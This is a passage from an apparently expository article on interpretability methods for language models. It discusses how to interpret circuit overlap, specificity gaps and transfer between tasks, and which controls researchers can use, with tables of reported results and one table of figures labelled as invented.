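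A circuit that is specific to addition should damage addition more than another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani measure this as

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points and removing the other circuits lowered it by 58 on average, the gap would be 2 points. The study used two attribution methods to find circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and two to find separate circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

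| Circuit and method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG is attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points between the two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a score that it passes back through the layers, keeping the total constant.

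Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific but less consistent, since only a small part of each prompt's circuit recurs across the task. The neuron circuit for indirect objects was an exception to the specificity result, because removing it did not reduce accuracy on that task.

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing the same number and kinds of components at random, so the model does depend on these circuits. But a researcher who compared them only with random circuits would easily mistake components that every task needs for a mechanism specific to one task.

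Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit. All six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the start of the text, which suggests a general role rather than a task-specific one.

A floor effect may account for part of the missing specificity. If removing MLP blocks damages a model so badly that it can hardly answer anything, accuracy will drop by about the same amount whichever circuit the blocks came from. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average values instead of zeros, but averages can also cause general damage. Their separate test of components found in only one of two circuits partly addresses this problem. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy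 by 95% on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition therefore seems to depend on some components of its own, which a comparison of whole circuits would miss.

The choice of method also had a large effect. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Someone who found the digit circuit with one method and the word circuit with another could mistake the difference between methods for a difference between formats.

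### When overlap and transfer disagree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports high overlap between the circuits for unrelated tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found much lower overlap, even between tasks that one would expect to be related. Their paper, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, asks whether language models separate the ability to produce correct language from the ability to use it for reasoning and remembering facts, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does.

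One study compared five tasks that test linguistic form with five that test language use. The form tasks included subject-verb agreement, matching "she" to "heroine", and giving the plural of an invented word. The use tasks included identifying indirect objects, tracking objects in boxes, and naming capitals. In each of five models, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance on each task.

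| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two form tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two use tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint of the same study. The grammar circuits do not form a clear group when measured by overlap. In transfer tests, however, circuits for form tasks work better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits work on them, all five form tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from individual coordinates of the components' outputs.

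A typical grammar circuit still recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another grammar task, so the results suggest that grammar tasks share some machinery rather than a single circuit. Hanna and colleagues caution that using a threshold other than 85% might change the results.

Overlap and transfer can differ because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have ten connections each, and the second task depends mostly on three of the connections in its circuit. If the circuits share only those three, their overlap is 3 / 17 = 0.18, but the first circuit may do well on the second task. If they share nine connections but the first circuit lacks one that the second task requires, the overlap is 9 / 11 = 0.82, but transfer may fail completely.

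The study also shows that higher-than-chance overlap means little. Nearly all pairs of circuits, including those for unrelated tasks, overlapped significantly more than random circuits of the same sizes. Every circuit included every MLP block. When Hanna and colleagues removed the parts common to all tasks, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

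Their results give some support to Merullo and colleagues' older claim. Circuits for indirect objects, coloured objects and objects in boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, well above the median of 0.11 for all pairs, so these tasks may share more than what every task needs. But the three no longer formed a clear group when the researchers measured transfer instead of overlap.

An overlap of 0.56 in one study and 0.11 in another need not mean that the models differ. Counting connections instead of components explains part of the gap, but Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most circuits made of whole components. Circuit size may also contribute. Those circuits contained about a quarter of all components, while Li and Subramani kept the top tenth for each prompt. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, so a circuit with a quarter of these has 264 components,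 and MLP blocks can make up at most 12% of it. In a much smaller circuit, the same blocks could be the majority, which would raise the overlap between any two tasks.

### Reading an overlap figure

Overlap between the circuits for two forms of a task means little without at least three comparisons. The invented figures below show how the same overlap could have opposite interpretations in two models.

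| Circuits compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits and sums in words | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repeated searches on sums in the same form | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Sums in digits and capital cities in words | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Random circuits of the same sizes | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In model A, the overlap between the digit and word circuits is nearly as high as the search method allows and three times the overlap with an unrelated task. In model B, the search is much more repeatable, so an overlap of 0.30 is low, and it is barely higher than the overlap with an unrelated task. The overlap between digits and words is six times the random baseline in both models, so comparing it with that baseline alone doesn't distinguish them.

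The unrelated task should be in the same form as the counterpart. If the matched pair is sums in digits and sums in words, for example, the unrelated task could be naming capital cities in words. Comparing it with sums in digits changes the form, as the matched pair does, but also changes the task. If the unrelated task were in digits too, the circuits might overlap because they process the same kind of input, which would make the baseline too high.

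Some matched-pair studies already include one of these comparisons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their search on separate halves of the English data, and Zhang and colleagues compared the English and Chinese names task with an unrelated English task. De Varda and colleagues did not compare their arithmetic overlaps with those from repeated searches, so it is unclear how low the overlaps really are. Their per-problem predictions and patching don't depend on those figures.

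### Controls for each kind of error

A researcher should first repeat the search on new prompts in each form, to avoid mistaking a different circuit for a different mechanism. If circuits from the same form differ as much as circuits from different forms, there is no structural difference to explain. If they differ less, the researcher can keep only the connections that recur in most searches and test whether those transfer. In the copying task, keeping only those connections raised accuracy by about 5 points.

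A transfer test should run in both directions and at edge level, using circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit can work on more tasks just by containing more of the model. Even then, a failure to transfer may come only from differences in how the circuits read the input. The test should also include a case with a known difference, such as the two-rule transformers, to show that it can detect one.

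Researchers need other comparisons to avoid mistaking shared components for a shared mechanism. Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, shows whether it matters at all. Comparing it with circuits from an unrelated task shows whether it matters for this task in particular. If sums in digits and sums in words share a mechanism, removing the digit circuit should hurt sums in words more than removing a circuit for capital cities does. It should also hurt sums in words more than it hurts questions about capitals. Otherwise, the digit circuit may simply do work that many tasks need. Reporting accuracy after each removal, as well as the difference, would reveal a floor effect.

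A search on mixed data can produce a circuit that passes all of these tests but contains two mechanisms. Causal swaps between forms help detect this, such as patching the operation from a word problem into a digit problem before the answer appears. As a control, the same swap from an unrelated task should not change the answer in the same way.

Repeating everything takes a lot of compute. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU time, even though the largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters. Attribution methods are much faster, but their circuits may have to be larger to work as well. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger Pythia models. They needed two to five times as many connections to recover half of the models' accuracy. A researcher who uses a faster search therefore has to check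 that each circuit works on the task it was found on before testing it on the counterpart task.
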